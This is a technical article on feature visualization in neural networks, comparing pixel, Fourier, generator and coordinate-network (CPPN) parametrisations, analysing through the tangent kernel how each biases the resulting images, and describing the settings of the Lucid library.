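# Coordinate networks and other image parametrisations in neural network feature visualization

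## Feature visualization and the choice of what to optimise

Feature visualization, often called activation maximization in the literature, is a way of finding out what a part of a neural network responds to. Researchers run a computer search for an input image that makes that part respond as strongly as possible, then look at the image. The search changes the image but not the network. Researchers developed the method on networks that classify photographs and now also apply it to models of the brain's visual system.

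The search can vary the colour values of the pixels directly, or it can vary the numbers behind some other way of drawing an image, such as the strengths of a set of overlaid waves or the weights of a small neural network that computes a colour for every position on the canvas. Each method makes some patterns easy to produce and others difficult or impossible. If the finished picture shows a smooth curve or a mirror symmetry, it can therefore be unclear whether the studied part of the network responds to that pattern or the drawing method tends to produce it.

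### What the search maximises

The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe the same search for a preferred stimulus in artificial neural networks, except that a computer can build the stimulus from scratch.

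The unit, the part of the network under study, can be a neuron, a channel or a class output. Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. A filter's output at a single position is a neuron, and its outputs at all positions form a channel. A class output is the score that the network computes for a class such as "bell pepper" or "school bus". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used whole channels for most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, whose method much later work follows. For classes, they preferred the raw score to the final probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of rival classes. They also leave open the possibility that the probability is just harder to optimise.

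Write a(x) for the activation of the unit when the network sees the image x. Feature visualization looks for

x* = arg max a(x)

and approaches it by gradient ascent:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

The search starts from random noise. At each step, the program computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, then moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, by an amount set by ε. Training a network uses the same method to adjust the weights instead of the pixels.

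Researchers also search large collections of photographs for those that activate a unit most. But if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, they can't tell from that photograph alone whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. An image built by optimisation should contain what raises the activation and leave out what merely tends to appear with it.

### Noise, and what researchers do about it

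Plain ascent on pixels usually fails by producing high-frequency noise, in which brightness and colour flip back and forth over a few pixels. Nguyen and colleagues give an example for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a standard image classifier. The image strongly activates the output and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only noise.

Nobody fully understands why this happens. Olah and colleagues attribute much of it to strided convolutions and pooling, which shrink the network's internal image from layer to layer and create checkerboard patterns in the gradient as it passes back through them. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, add that natural images consist mostly of coarse variation, while the gradient often has large fine-grained components, so ascent leads away from anything like a photograph. The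 noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier answer wrongly. The unit does respond to such patterns, but this is little help in understanding how it responds to ordinary pictures.

The same problem occurs with newer targets. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) visualised units inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. In the tuning runs, the visualisation of every unit collapsed into high-frequency noise unless it started from an already plausible image.

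The oldest remedy is to subtract a penalty and maximise a(x) − R(x), where R(x) is large for images the researcher considers implausible. R may be the sum of the squared pixel values or the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. *SALVE* (2025), a method for finding and editing a network's internal features, uses both. But total variation suppresses sharp edges along with noise, because both make neighbouring pixels differ.

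A different approach is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, which in effect maximises the average of a(τ(x)) over many small random transformations τ. A pattern that raises the activation only when its pixels are exactly aligned stops doing so after a shift of one or two pixels, so the search stops building it up. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. Small disturbances of this kind remain standard. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses them because optimising the objective alone often produces high-frequency artifacts.

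Researchers mostly choose settings such as the strength of a penalty or the size of a rotation by eye. Szokalski and Modrzejewski note that the field still has no accepted measure of whether a picture is interpretable, and they changed a setting only when the new one looked better. This is a sensible way to get clear pictures, but it also lets the researcher's idea of what a feature should look like influence the result.

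The remaining remedy is to change what the search varies. Instead of the pixels it adjusts a list of parameters θ, and a function g turns them into the image: x = g(θ). The function g is the parametrisation. The chain rule carries the gradient from the image back to the parameters,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ε Jᵀ ∂a/∂x

where J is the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every parameter. Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, make the general point that any drawing process will do, as long as one can differentiate it. The objective remains the activation of the unit. All three remedies can operate in the same search, and they often do.

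### Four ways to draw the image

In the pixel parametrisation, θ is the image itself. Each pixel can change independently, so the parametrisation can represent any image, including noise.

A Fourier parametrisation represents the image as a sum of waves, from ones as wide as the image to ones a few pixels wide, and optimisation adjusts the strength and position of each wave. Researchers usually scale down the fine waves so that their strength grows slowly during optimisation. For example, *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) weights a wave of frequency f by 1/f^α. The method can still produce any image if it uses the full set of waves.

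A learned generator is a network trained beforehand to turn a short code into a realistic picture. The search varies the code, so it can find only pictures that the generator can produce. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the code has 4,096 numbers and the generator was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

A coordinate network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. It runs once for every pixel, and θ consists of its weights and biases. One such network draws one image, as *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) stresses, whereas a generator can draw many. Changing a single weight alters the colour in many places at once. The basic designs tend to produce smooth pictures without fine detail, which *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis* (2019) aims to correct.

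### Where coordinate networks came from

People in computer vision and graphics call coordinate networks implicit neural representations (INRs), because the image exists only implicitly, in the weights, until someone evaluates the network at a position. Papers on feature visualization mostly use the name compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which comes from research on artificial evolution.

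Stanley (2006) introduced the compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) in *Exploiting Regularity Without Development*, with a journal version in 2007. He wanted the regularity of living bodies without simulating their growth. An embryo lays down chemical gradients along its main axes and builds further structure on top of them, and Stanley replaced the gradients with plain functions of position. A Gaussian is symmetric about its centre, so anything computed from it alone is mirror-symmetric. A sine repeats, so it gives a row of segments. Feeding the Gaussian into the sine gives two sets of segments with opposite orientation. A CPPN is a network of such compositions, in which each node may apply a different function.

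Stanley evolved these networks instead of fitting them to a target. The evolutionary algorithm started from minimal networks and added nodes and connections over the generations, while a person chose which patterns would breed. He counted the appearance of symmetry, repetition and repetition with variation as a success.

Others soon applied CPPNs to image classifiers. *Convolution by Evolution* (2016) cites earlier work that had evolved CPPN images as adversarial examples for ImageNet classifiers, and describes a differentiable kind of pattern-producing network. Mordvintsev and colleagues then combined these ideas for feature visualization. Instead of using evolution, they sent the gradient of the unit's activation back through the classifier and the image into the weights of the CPPN. They promised mainly artistic benefits, namely pictures of unlimited resolution with a look that reminded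 them of light-painting. They also reported that the CPPN's number of layers, activation functions and normalisation all strongly affect the look of the pictures.

Stanley chose his functions because they produce symmetry and repetition, so it is hard to tell from images made with his kind of network whether a unit responds to symmetry and repetition. A designer can reduce this problem by leaving out the Gaussians and sines, but the network will then have some other built-in tendency.

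### What the pictures are for

These choices matter because researchers use the pictures first of all to name what a unit detects, and a single picture can mislead. In an example from Olah and colleagues, optimising an image for one channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When they optimised for several pictures that differed from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. Fur texture was a better description, and it also fit the photographs that activated the channel, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

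Much recent work names the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimised an image for one such feature and obtained strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The photographs that activated the feature had no object or texture in common, and they say that the photographs alone do not clearly show what unites them. The optimised image suggested "diagonal composition", and a second look at the photographs supported this reading. The second look was needed because the diagonal could have come from the starting image or the smoothing, in which case the name would have been wrong.

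Pictures are also used to make comparisons. *Probing the Probes* compares the images from two ways of locating a concept such as "boat" or "horse" inside a network, and finds them largely alike. Zhu and Cangelosi compare four classifiers. They take the small repeated motifs in MobileNet's pictures as a sign that it relies on local features, and the diffuse pictures from a vision transformer (a network that relates all regions of the image to one another at once) as a sign of global processing. All four searches used the same Fourier parametrisation and 1,000 steps. This is fairer than using different settings for each network, but it doesn't make the comparison reliable. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a prior may suit one network better than another, and that networks of different depth often need different settings. A diffuse picture could therefore result from either a diffuse representation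 or a search that worked badly.

A wrong interpretation of a visualization is easier to catch in debugging. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make an image-captioning network produce a sentence about a bird on a branch, and the search returned branches without birds. This could have been a quirk of the generator, so they used an image editor to remove the bird from a real photograph and ran the captioner again. It still reported a bird.

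Such checks take more work with biological neurons. Two teams have used learned generators to make stimuli for neurons in living macaques, and some of the images resembled monkeys and human nurses whom the animal often met. Other researchers first train a response model, a network that predicts the recorded responses, and run the search on that. A misleading image can lead researchers to test the wrong stimulus or attribute to a brain area a preference it doesn't have.

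Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, object to generators for exactly this reason: a face in the picture may come from the generator's store of faces and not from the brain area. They worked with TRIBE v2, a model that predicts human brain activity from video, and used a Fourier parametrisation instead. For the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, the search gave eye-like regions, nose ridges and jaw outlines. The best image raised the predicted response to 0.34, against 0.08 for a photograph of a face. (One of the five face-area images on display is a substitute, the clearest face their procedure had ever produced.)

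Bladon and Bent use no learned priors, but their approach has other priors, even though they present it as free of them. They defined the waves on a 64 × 64 grid inside a 256 × 256 image, which limited the search to spatial frequencies up to about a quarter of the maximum the pixels could carry, and they added a small penalty on the strength of the waves. Their reading of the face area still holds, because a set of waves contains no faces. The comparison between early and later visual areas, where the shapes grow larger from one area to the next, also holds up fairly well, because every area had the same settings. The absolute size of the finest detail is less reliable, because the grid limited how small it could be.

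## Why the same objective gives different pictures

The pictures can change completely when researchers replace pixels with waves or a coordinate network, even though the unit and its activation function stay the same. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gives four reasons. These overlap in practice, and a single formula explains much of what they have in common.

### Four reasons

A new parametrisation can make the optimisation easier. Gradient ascent is slow when the objective is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Optimisers often correct for this by rescaling the gradient, called preconditioning, which is equivalent to running ordinary ascent in another parametrisation. Mordvintsev and colleagues demonstrate the benefit on style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. Style transfer worked well with VGG, a family of image classifiers, and poorly with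 most others. When they optimised the strengths of waves instead of pixels, they got good pictures from a network that had not produced any before. The only evidence is how the pictures look. Their code also shifted and rotated the image at random, which some earlier implementations did not do, so the waves may not account for all of the improvement.

The parametrisation also affects which solution the search finds. An activation usually has many local maxima, and each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead the search to it. Changing the parametrisation enlarges some basins and shrinks others.

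Some parametrisations can produce only a limited set of images, called the reachable set, and the search finds the best image it can within that set. The constraint may be as simple as a black border. A coordinate network has a subtler constraint that requires neighbouring pixels to have similar colours, to a degree that depends on the architecture.

Finally, the parameters may describe an object other than a flat image. Mordvintsev and colleagues optimised the surface texture of a 3D rabbit, at each step rendering it from a new random angle and passing that view to the classifier. A texture that excites the unit from only one angle therefore scores poorly. In effect, this also changes the objective from the activation for one image to the average activation over many views.

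### How a push on one pixel moves the others

Ascent on pixels adds η∇a to the image, where ∇a is the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels and η is the step size. Ascent on parameters adds ηJᵀ∇a to θ instead, with J as before the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the parameters, and the new θ redraws the image. For a small step the image changes by J times the change in θ, so

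Δx ≈ η JJᵀ∇a

The matrix JJᵀ is the tangent kernel. Its entry for pixels i and j is the sum over all parameters θₖ of (∂xᵢ/∂θₖ)(∂xⱼ/∂θₖ), which is large when the same parameters move both pixels the same way. In the pixel parametrisation every pixel has its own parameter, so JJᵀ is the identity matrix and a push on one pixel moves only that pixel. The pixels of a coordinate network all depend on the same weights, so a push on one generally moves many others.

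Most work on this formula concerns fitting an image to data, but *The Neural Tangent Link Between CNN Denoisers and Non-Local Filters* (2020) derives the step for a general loss, so it also holds for a unit's activation. To first order, the activation rises by η|Jᵀ∇a|², which is never negative. Two parametrisations can therefore both raise the activation steadily while producing quite different pictures, and a researcher can't tell this from the rising activation.

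If g is linear, the formula is exact. In a neural network, J changes as the weights change, but the theory assumes a fixed kernel, which *Analysis of Deep Image Prior and Exploiting Self-Guidance for Image Reconstruction* (2024) calls its critical assumption. Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems* that this assumption holds exactly only for infinitely wide networks. They also tested the formula on a three-layer convolutional network with 256 channels that removed noise from a one-dimensional signal. With the kernel from the start of training, the formula closely predicted the quality of the result over time. For narrow networks, it is a guide to the early steps and less reliable later.

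### A picture with two pixels

Take an image of two pixels and draw it from two parameters, s and d:

x₁ = 3s + d
x₂ = 3s − d

The parameter s brightens both pixels, and d sets the contrast between them. Any pair of brightnesses is possible. The derivatives give

J = [[3, 1], [3, −1]] and JJᵀ = [[10, 8], [8, 10]]

If the unit depends only on pixel 1, with a(x) = x₁, its gradient is (1, 0). Ascent on pixels brightens only pixel 1. Ascent on s and d changes the image by η(10, 8), so it brightens pixel 2 almost as much as pixel 1, even though pixel 2 has no effect on the unit. Someone looking at the picture would conclude that the unit responds to overall brightness.

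The kernel here acts like a blur on the gradient, since each pixel's update is 10 times its own gradient plus 8 times its neighbour's. It multiplies a gradient in the shared pattern (1, 1) by 18 and one in the contrast pattern (1, −1) by 2, so the shared pattern develops nine times as fast. In larger networks the fast patterns are usually the smooth ones, a tendency known as spectral bias.

*Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (Heckel and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) gives the general rule for a linear parametrisation fitted to a target image. Each pattern has a strength σ², here 18 for the shared pattern and 2 for the contrast, and each step of size η multiplies the remaining error in that pattern by 1 − ησ². With η = 0.05, this factor is 0.1 for the shared pattern and 0.9 for the contrast.

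### Preference and constraint

Without any limit on the image, the search for the unit above never ends. After t steps the image is ηt(10, 8), which gets brighter and brighter but always has pixel 2 at 80 per cent of pixel 1. More steps do nothing to remove the false brightness. With a limit on the norm, brightening pixel 2 uses up part of the allowance without raising the activation. A simple version subtracts half the squared norm and maximises x₁ − ½(x₁² + x₂²), whose best image is (1, 0). This is the same as fitting the image to the target (1, 0), so Heckel and Soltanolkotabi's rule applies. Starting from a black image with η = 0.05, the search goes as follows, first with both parameters and then with d removed:

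| Steps | Image from s and d | Image from s alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.40) | (0.45, 0.45) |
| 2 | (0.59, 0.40) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 10 | (0.83, 0.17) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 50 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.50, 0.50) |

With both parameters, the parametrisation only biases the search towards equal pixels. This bias dominates the early picture and then fades. Removing d makes equality a constraint, because x₁ and x₂ both equal 3s. The search then settles on the best image with equal pixels, and more steps, another starting point or a better optimiser won't change this.

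Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their preconditioner only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends. In the two-pixel example under the norm limit, preconditioning doesn't change the end point, but it does change the picture a researcher gets by stopping after two steps. Olah and colleagues found that their images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so typical searches probably stop well before the end point.

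Image restoration offers larger examples of both cases, though with convolutional generators rather than coordinate networks. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) fitted an untrained network with two million parameters to one image at a time. The network fitted a photograph quickly, with or without added noise, but was much slower on white noise and on the same photograph with its pixels shuffled. The shuffled version contains the same colours, so the delay must come from their arrangement. Given a photograph damaged by JPEG compression, the network had drawn most of the picture without the blocky artifacts after 2,400 steps, but it had reproduced them too by 50,000 steps, so it has a preference against the artifacts but can still produce them.

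A network with too few parameters can produce only some images. *Deep Decoder* (2018) proves, for a one-layer version of its small generator, that the share of noise it can fit depends on the number of parameters relative to the number of output values. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) gives this share as roughly p/n for p parameters and n outputs. The two-pixel image without d matches this estimate, because its one parameter can capture only the part of random noise in which the pixels are equal, which on average holds half the energy.

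The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. For the three-layer network above, Alkhouri and colleagues found that the kernel's strongest pattern was more than 4,000 times as strong as its weakest. In a network with 15 hidden layers, the ratio exceeded 10¹⁰. Consider a search that runs for 2,560 steps, the number Olah and colleagues used, with the largest step size that the strongest pattern comfortably allows, η = 1/σ² for that pattern. If the kernel stays fixed, the search corrects a little under half of the error in the weakest pattern when the ratio is 4,000, and less than a millionth when it is 10¹⁰. The deeper network may be able to draw its weakest pattern, but the pattern would not appear in any practical number of steps.

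A nonlinear parametrisation can also trap the search. In *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022) show that a smooth parametrisation can create stationary points that the original problem does not have. The global optimum over the reachable set stays the same, but the search may stop somewhere else. Olah and colleagues' claim that preconditioning does not move the minima is right for a fixed, invertible change of variables. Suppose instead that one pixel has brightness x = 3θ − θ³, and that the unit's activation increases with brightness up to x = 18. Starting from θ = 0, ascent stops at θ = 1, where x = 2 and the derivative is zero. The pixel reaches x = 18 at θ = −3, but to get there the search would first have to make it darker. More steps don't help here either, even though the parametrisation can produce every brightness.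 A researcher who always gets the same pattern therefore can't conclude that the parametrisation permits no other, and should at least try different starting points.

### When the unit is indifferent

So far, darkening pixel 2 has helped because the norm was limited. Suppose the norm is unlimited, and the unit responds most strongly when x₁ = 1, whatever the value of x₂. Then (1, 0), (1, 0.8) and (1, 5) are all equally good. Starting from a black image, ascent on pixels ends at (1, 0), while ascent on s and d moves along (10, 8) and ends at (1, 0.8). The gradient vanishes there, so running it for longer changes nothing, and the value 0.8 comes entirely from the parametrisation.

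*When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) gives the general result for linear problems with a fixed preconditioner. Among solutions that fit equally well, descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, where the preconditioner defines the norm. In the example, this is the image with the smallest s² + d². The image (1, 0.8) needs s = 0.3 and d = 0.1, so its s² + d² is 0.1. For the image (1, 0), it is about 0.28, because contrast requires a large d.

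The optimiser also affects the result. Olah and colleagues used Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. In this example, s and d would then move by equal amounts, and the search would end at (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0.8). *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (2026) shows that with some optimisers that rescale directions unequally, the end point depends even on the step size. It also gives numerical evidence of this for a simplified relative of Adam. The tangent kernel therefore does not fully describe the bias in a typical visualization, and comparing parametrisations requires holding the optimiser and its settings fixed as well.

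Ulyanov and colleagues filled holes in photographs using an objective that compares only the surviving pixels with the original. Optimising the pixels directly would leave the missing ones at their starting values. When they instead optimised the weights of a network that generates the image, it filled the holes with plausible texture from the surroundings. Given the same surviving pixels, deeper networks did better, while skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers, made the results much worse.

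A parametrisation sometimes fills in missing pixels correctly. Suppose the true image is (1, 1) and only pixel 1 survives. The parametrisation with s alone recovers the image exactly, whereas s and d give (1, 0.8). Alkhouri and colleagues present a general theorem that recovery from noiseless data is exact if the kernel can produce the true image but can't produce any of the image's unseen part separately. The missing pixels of a damaged photograph have true values because there was an original, but in feature visualization there is no true value for pixel 2 if the unit doesn't depend on it. Whatever value the parametrisation puts there, viewers can't tell from the picture that the pixel has no effect on the unit.

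One remedy is to show which parts of the image matter little to the unit. Mordvintsev and colleagues gave each pixel an opacity and placed the image over a new random background at every step. To stop the image from becoming opaque everywhere, they multiplied the objective by one minus the average opacity. Parts that matter little to the unit should then become transparent. This depends on how heavily the new factor weighs against the activation, so a transparent region may still have a weak effect.

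### Two searches that share a parameter

The tangent kernel also explains how a parametrisation changes basins of attraction. Mordvintsev and colleagues wanted a series of pictures that moved gradually from one neuron to another, but eyes and other landmarks changed position between frames because each search started from different noise. They therefore made each frame by adding an image unique to that frame to one shared by all frames, then passed the sum through a function that keeps the colours in range.

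They illustrate the idea with two variables, x and y, that each minimise L(z) = (z² − 1)². Each can settle at 1 or −1. If they start at random and move independently, they end with the same sign half of the time. Now give them a shared parameter p and write x = u + p and y = v + p. The derivatives give

JJᵀ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

so each variable receives twice its own push plus the other's. The kernel multiplies changes that the two variables have in common by 3 and changes in their difference by 1.

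When x starts at 0.5 and y at −0.1, the push on each variable, −L′(z) = 4z(1 − z²), is 1.5 for x and about −0.4 for y. If the variables were optimised independently, x would go to 1 and y to −1. With the shared parameter, y initially moves at 1.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.7 per unit of step size, so it rises past zero and both variables end at 1. The same four solutions remain, but this starting point is now in the basin of a different one. From x = 0.5 and y = −0.5, the pushes are equal and opposite, and x still goes to 1 and y to −1.

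Near zero the effect is strong because the sum of the variables grows like e¹²ᵗ and their difference only like e⁴ᵗ, so almost any sufficiently small random start leads to agreement. Farther out, the coupling can have the opposite effect. From x = 2 and y = 0.3, the strong downward push on x also moves y below zero, so the variables start with the same sign but end with different ones. The shared parameter also makes the starting points more alike. If u, v and p are independent normal variables with equal spread, x and y start with the same sign two-thirds of the time.

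Mordvintsev and colleagues also penalised differences between neighbouring frames in their final pictures, so the shared image was not the only cause of the alignment. An eye that stays in the same place from frame to frame is therefore no evidence that the two neurons respond more strongly to an eye in that position.

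## Building a coordinate network and fitting it to a unit

Mordvintsev and colleagues published the code for their coordinate networks in Lucid, an open-source library for feature visualization. *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons* (Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to response models of macaque neurons. *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex* (Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues, 2025) revised the design.

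### The procedure

The program first lays out a grid with one position per pixel, so a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 positions. In Lucid, x and y each run from −√3 to √3 in equal steps.

Every position then passes through the same small network. Each hidden layer multiplies the values from the layer before by its weights, adds its biases and applies an activation function φ. The network computes the colour at each position independently of the neighbouring colours, and the picture is coherent only because all positions share the same weights. Software usually does this calculation for the whole grid at once, as a convolution with 1 × 1 filters.

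The last layer can produce any number, but colours have a fixed range. Lucid therefore applies the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which gives values between 0 and 1 for red, green and blue. Baroni's and Bashiri's teams generate greyscale images and use tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1.

Some versions then fix the mean and contrast. If u is the drawn image, with mean ū and standard deviation s, the studied network receives

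x = m + c(u − ū)/s

where m and c are the chosen mean and contrast. Doubling the contrast of u leaves x unchanged, so the search can't raise the activation simply by making the picture starker. Baroni and colleagues give two reasons for this step. It makes responses to different images comparable, and it concentrates the pattern in the part of the image that the neuron responds to, because contrast spent elsewhere uses up the allowance.

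Finally, the program runs the network being studied on the image, reads the unit's activation, and backpropagates the gradient to the weights of the coordinate network.

```
P = grid of positions, one per pixel
θ = starting weights and biases

repeat T times:
    for each position (x, y) in P:
        h = (x, y)
        for each hidden layer k:
            h = φ(W_k h + b_k)
        image(x, y) = squash(W_out h + b_out)
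    input = rescale(image)            # optional
    a = activation of the unit for input
    g = ∂a/∂θ                         # studied network stays fixed
    θ = θ + Adam's step for g

keep θ, which can redraw the image at any size
```

### Lucid's settings and the reasons for them

Lucid uses eight hidden layers of 24 channels. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* does not derive these numbers and encourages readers to try others. More layers add detail, and keeping them narrow limits memory use, which is high because backpropagation needs the hidden values at every pixel. Even a 224×224-pixel image requires about 19 million of these values.

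The activation function takes the arctangent of each channel and outputs both the result and its square, so 24 channels become 48. The arctangent stays between −π/2 and π/2 however large its input, which keeps values from growing uncontrollably through many layers. The square is symmetric about zero, so it turns a soft edge into a soft band.

Most of the remaining constants keep the values in every layer at a typical size of about 1. Coordinates spread evenly between −√3 and √3 have a standard deviation of 1. Lucid divides the arctangent by 0.67 and its square by 0.6, their typical sizes when the input is standard normal. It draws the hidden weights from a normal distribution with variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. The weighted sum of n inputs then also has a typical size of about 1, so the values don't shrink toward zero or grow very large over eight layers.

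Lucid initializes the weights of the output layer to zero. The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so every search starts from the same flat grey image. The gradient reaches the hidden layers only through the output weights, so the hidden weights don't change at the first step. The first visible shapes are therefore mixtures of the 48 patterns that the random hidden weights produce, chosen for their effect on the unit. A different random start gives different patterns and possibly a different layout.

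It also helps to optimise a channel's value before its ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero, as Lucid's examples do. The starting image is a featureless grey, and if it gives the channel a negative value, the value after the ReLU has no gradient and the optimisation can't begin.

The optimiser is Adam, which suits a network whose layers receive gradients of very different sizes. Lucid runs it for 512 steps with a learning rate of 0.004 or 0.005, and saves images after 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 steps. Lucid also turns off the random shifts and rotations that pixel-based optimisation needs to suppress noise, presumably because the coordinate network rarely produces such fine noise. Its images therefore differ from ordinary pixel visualizations in both the parametrisation and the absence of these random transformations, so a comparison between them does not isolate the effect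 of either change.

By contrast, both cortical studies add a latent variable, so that one network can produce a family of images. They also feed the network sines and cosines of the coordinates to control how fine the patterns are.

| | Lucid | Baroni and colleagues | Bashiri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 8 of 24 channels | 8 of 15 units | 4 of 50 units |
| Activation function | arctangent and its square | leaky ReLU after batch normalisation | tanh |
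| Limit on the image | colour range only | fixed mean and contrast | fixed norm |
| Learning rate (Adam) | 0.004–0.005 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.001 |
| Steps | 512 | 1,000–24,000 | at least 500 |

Stopping after a fixed number of steps is convenient, but it may leave two units at quite different stages of optimisation. Bashiri and colleagues instead stop according to the activation. They first optimise an image pixel by pixel to find how strongly the neuron can respond. Every 50 steps, they compare the neuron's responses to the coordinate network's images with that value. For macaque neurons, the responses must average at least 90 per cent of it, and none may fall below 85 per cent. For simulated neurons, whose invariances are exact, the thresholds are 99 and 98 per cent. This rule is better for comparing units, but it requires the additional pixel optimisation.

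### When the fitting fails

Without a limit on contrast, the search tends to push pixels towards black or white. The slope of the sigmoid at brightness p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for mid-grey and about 0.01 at a brightness of 0.99. A pixel at 0.99 therefore passes back about a twenty-fifth as much gradient as a mid-grey one, which makes it hard to change. Bashiri and colleagues rescale every image to a fixed norm partly to prevent this saturation.

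Rescaling can cause a similar problem because it may push pixels outside the valid range. Baroni and colleagues clip such pixels in their macaque experiments, and a clipped pixel passes back no gradient. They chose a standard deviation of 0.15 to show the exciting features clearly without too much clipping. With their range of values, a pattern of equally strong light and dark pixels on a flat background begins to clip when it covers fewer than about 50 of the image's 8,649 pixels. This limit matters only for a neuron that responds to a very small part of the image.

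The rescaling also doesn't work with Lucid's grey start, because a flat image has s = 0 and the formula divides zero by zero at the first step. Combining the two requires small random output weights instead of zeros. Bashiri and colleagues draw their starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, which gives a faint picture that the rescaling can strengthen.

A picture may also fail to change at all. In a forum thread, *How to use network as an input parameter instead of a tensor*, someone rebuilding Lucid's network in another programming library reported that the loss fell but "nothing else changes". The thread doesn't settle the cause. The user's second attempt has two faults that would each be enough to spoil a search. It creates new random weights every time it draws the image, so the optimiser has no lasting weights to improve. It also gives the weights a variance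 of 1 instead of 1/n. With 16 channels per layer, the sums then have a typical size of 3 or 4, where tanh is almost flat and lets very little gradient through. (Lucent, a ready-made version of Lucid for the same library, keeps the original grid and defaults.)

Weights of unit variance are fine when the network will not be fitted. Ha (2016), in *A Diamond is Forever*, used them to make abstract art from random networks, where abrupt changes in the picture are welcome.

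There is less evidence on learning rates. The published values differ by a factor of 50, but they come from different architectures and objectives, so the spread doesn't show how sensitive any one network is. A rate taken from another design is only a starting point. Lucid includes a preliminary test that doesn't involve the unit. It fits the network to an image with two opposite corners black and the other two white. If the fit fails, there is a problem with the network itself.

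### Large shapes first

Mordvintsev and colleagues recorded videos of the search, which showed only the major patterns at first and fine detail later. They attribute this to the fact that each weight change affects the whole image. Deeper networks also produced finer detail than shallow ones. They judged both results by eye and did not measure how much fine detail the pictures contained at each stage.

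The global effect is easiest to see in a coordinate network with no hidden layers, whose brightness at (x, y) is w₁x + w₂y + b. Its derivatives with respect to the three parameters are x, y and 1, so the tangent kernel for two positions p and q is

xₚx_q + yₚy_q + 1

On Lucid's grid, pairing a corner with itself gives 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, pairing it with the centre gives 1, and pairing it with the opposite corner gives −5. If the unit responds only to one corner pixel, a step that brightens that pixel by 7 also brightens the centre by 1 and darkens the opposite corner by 5, which produces a brightness ramp across the whole canvas.

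Hidden layers allow more complicated shapes, but every weight is still used to compute every pixel. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* points out that any neuron's output can also be drawn as an image by evaluating it at every position. In Lucid's first layer, the arctangent of each channel is a soft straight edge running across the canvas. The next layer adds such edges together and applies a nonlinear function to the result, and so on up to the finished picture. Changing a weight in the first layer tilts or sharpens an edge that all later patterns may depend on, while changing an output weight adds or removes some of a pattern that fills the canvas. To change only one small area, the search has to make many weight changes that cancel out everywhere else, which takes more steps.

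The order in which shapes appear is therefore poor evidence of what the unit responds to most. For example, the image could show a broad curve at step 32 and fur at step 512 even if the unit responds mostly to fur.

Mordvintsev and colleagues call their own comparison with light-painting fragile, because beams of light only add up, while a network can also have negative weights. They also describe a coordinate network as limiting the compositional complexity of the image. Part of the distinctive look they liked therefore comes from this limit and would appear for any unit.

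### Larger pictures from the same weights

Once the search has finished, the network can draw the image on a denser grid. Ha describes memory as the only limit on the image's size, and *generating large images from latent vectors* (2016) explains how rescaling the coordinates lets a viewer zoom in or out. *Compositional Pattern Producing GAN* (2017) uses the same property in an image generator that can produce images at sizes it wasn't trained on. *Interactive CPPNs in GLSL* (Snelgrove and Tesfaldet, 2018) translates fitted networks into pixel shaders, small programs that a graphics card runs once per pixel, so that the images can be redrawn interactively.

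Lucid fits its network at 224 × 224 pixels and redraws some pictures at 800 × 800. Both grids run from −√3 to √3 but share only their four corners. The other 639,996 positions in the 800 × 800 grid lie between those used for fitting, and their colours played no direct part in the search. The network computes these colours with the same formula.

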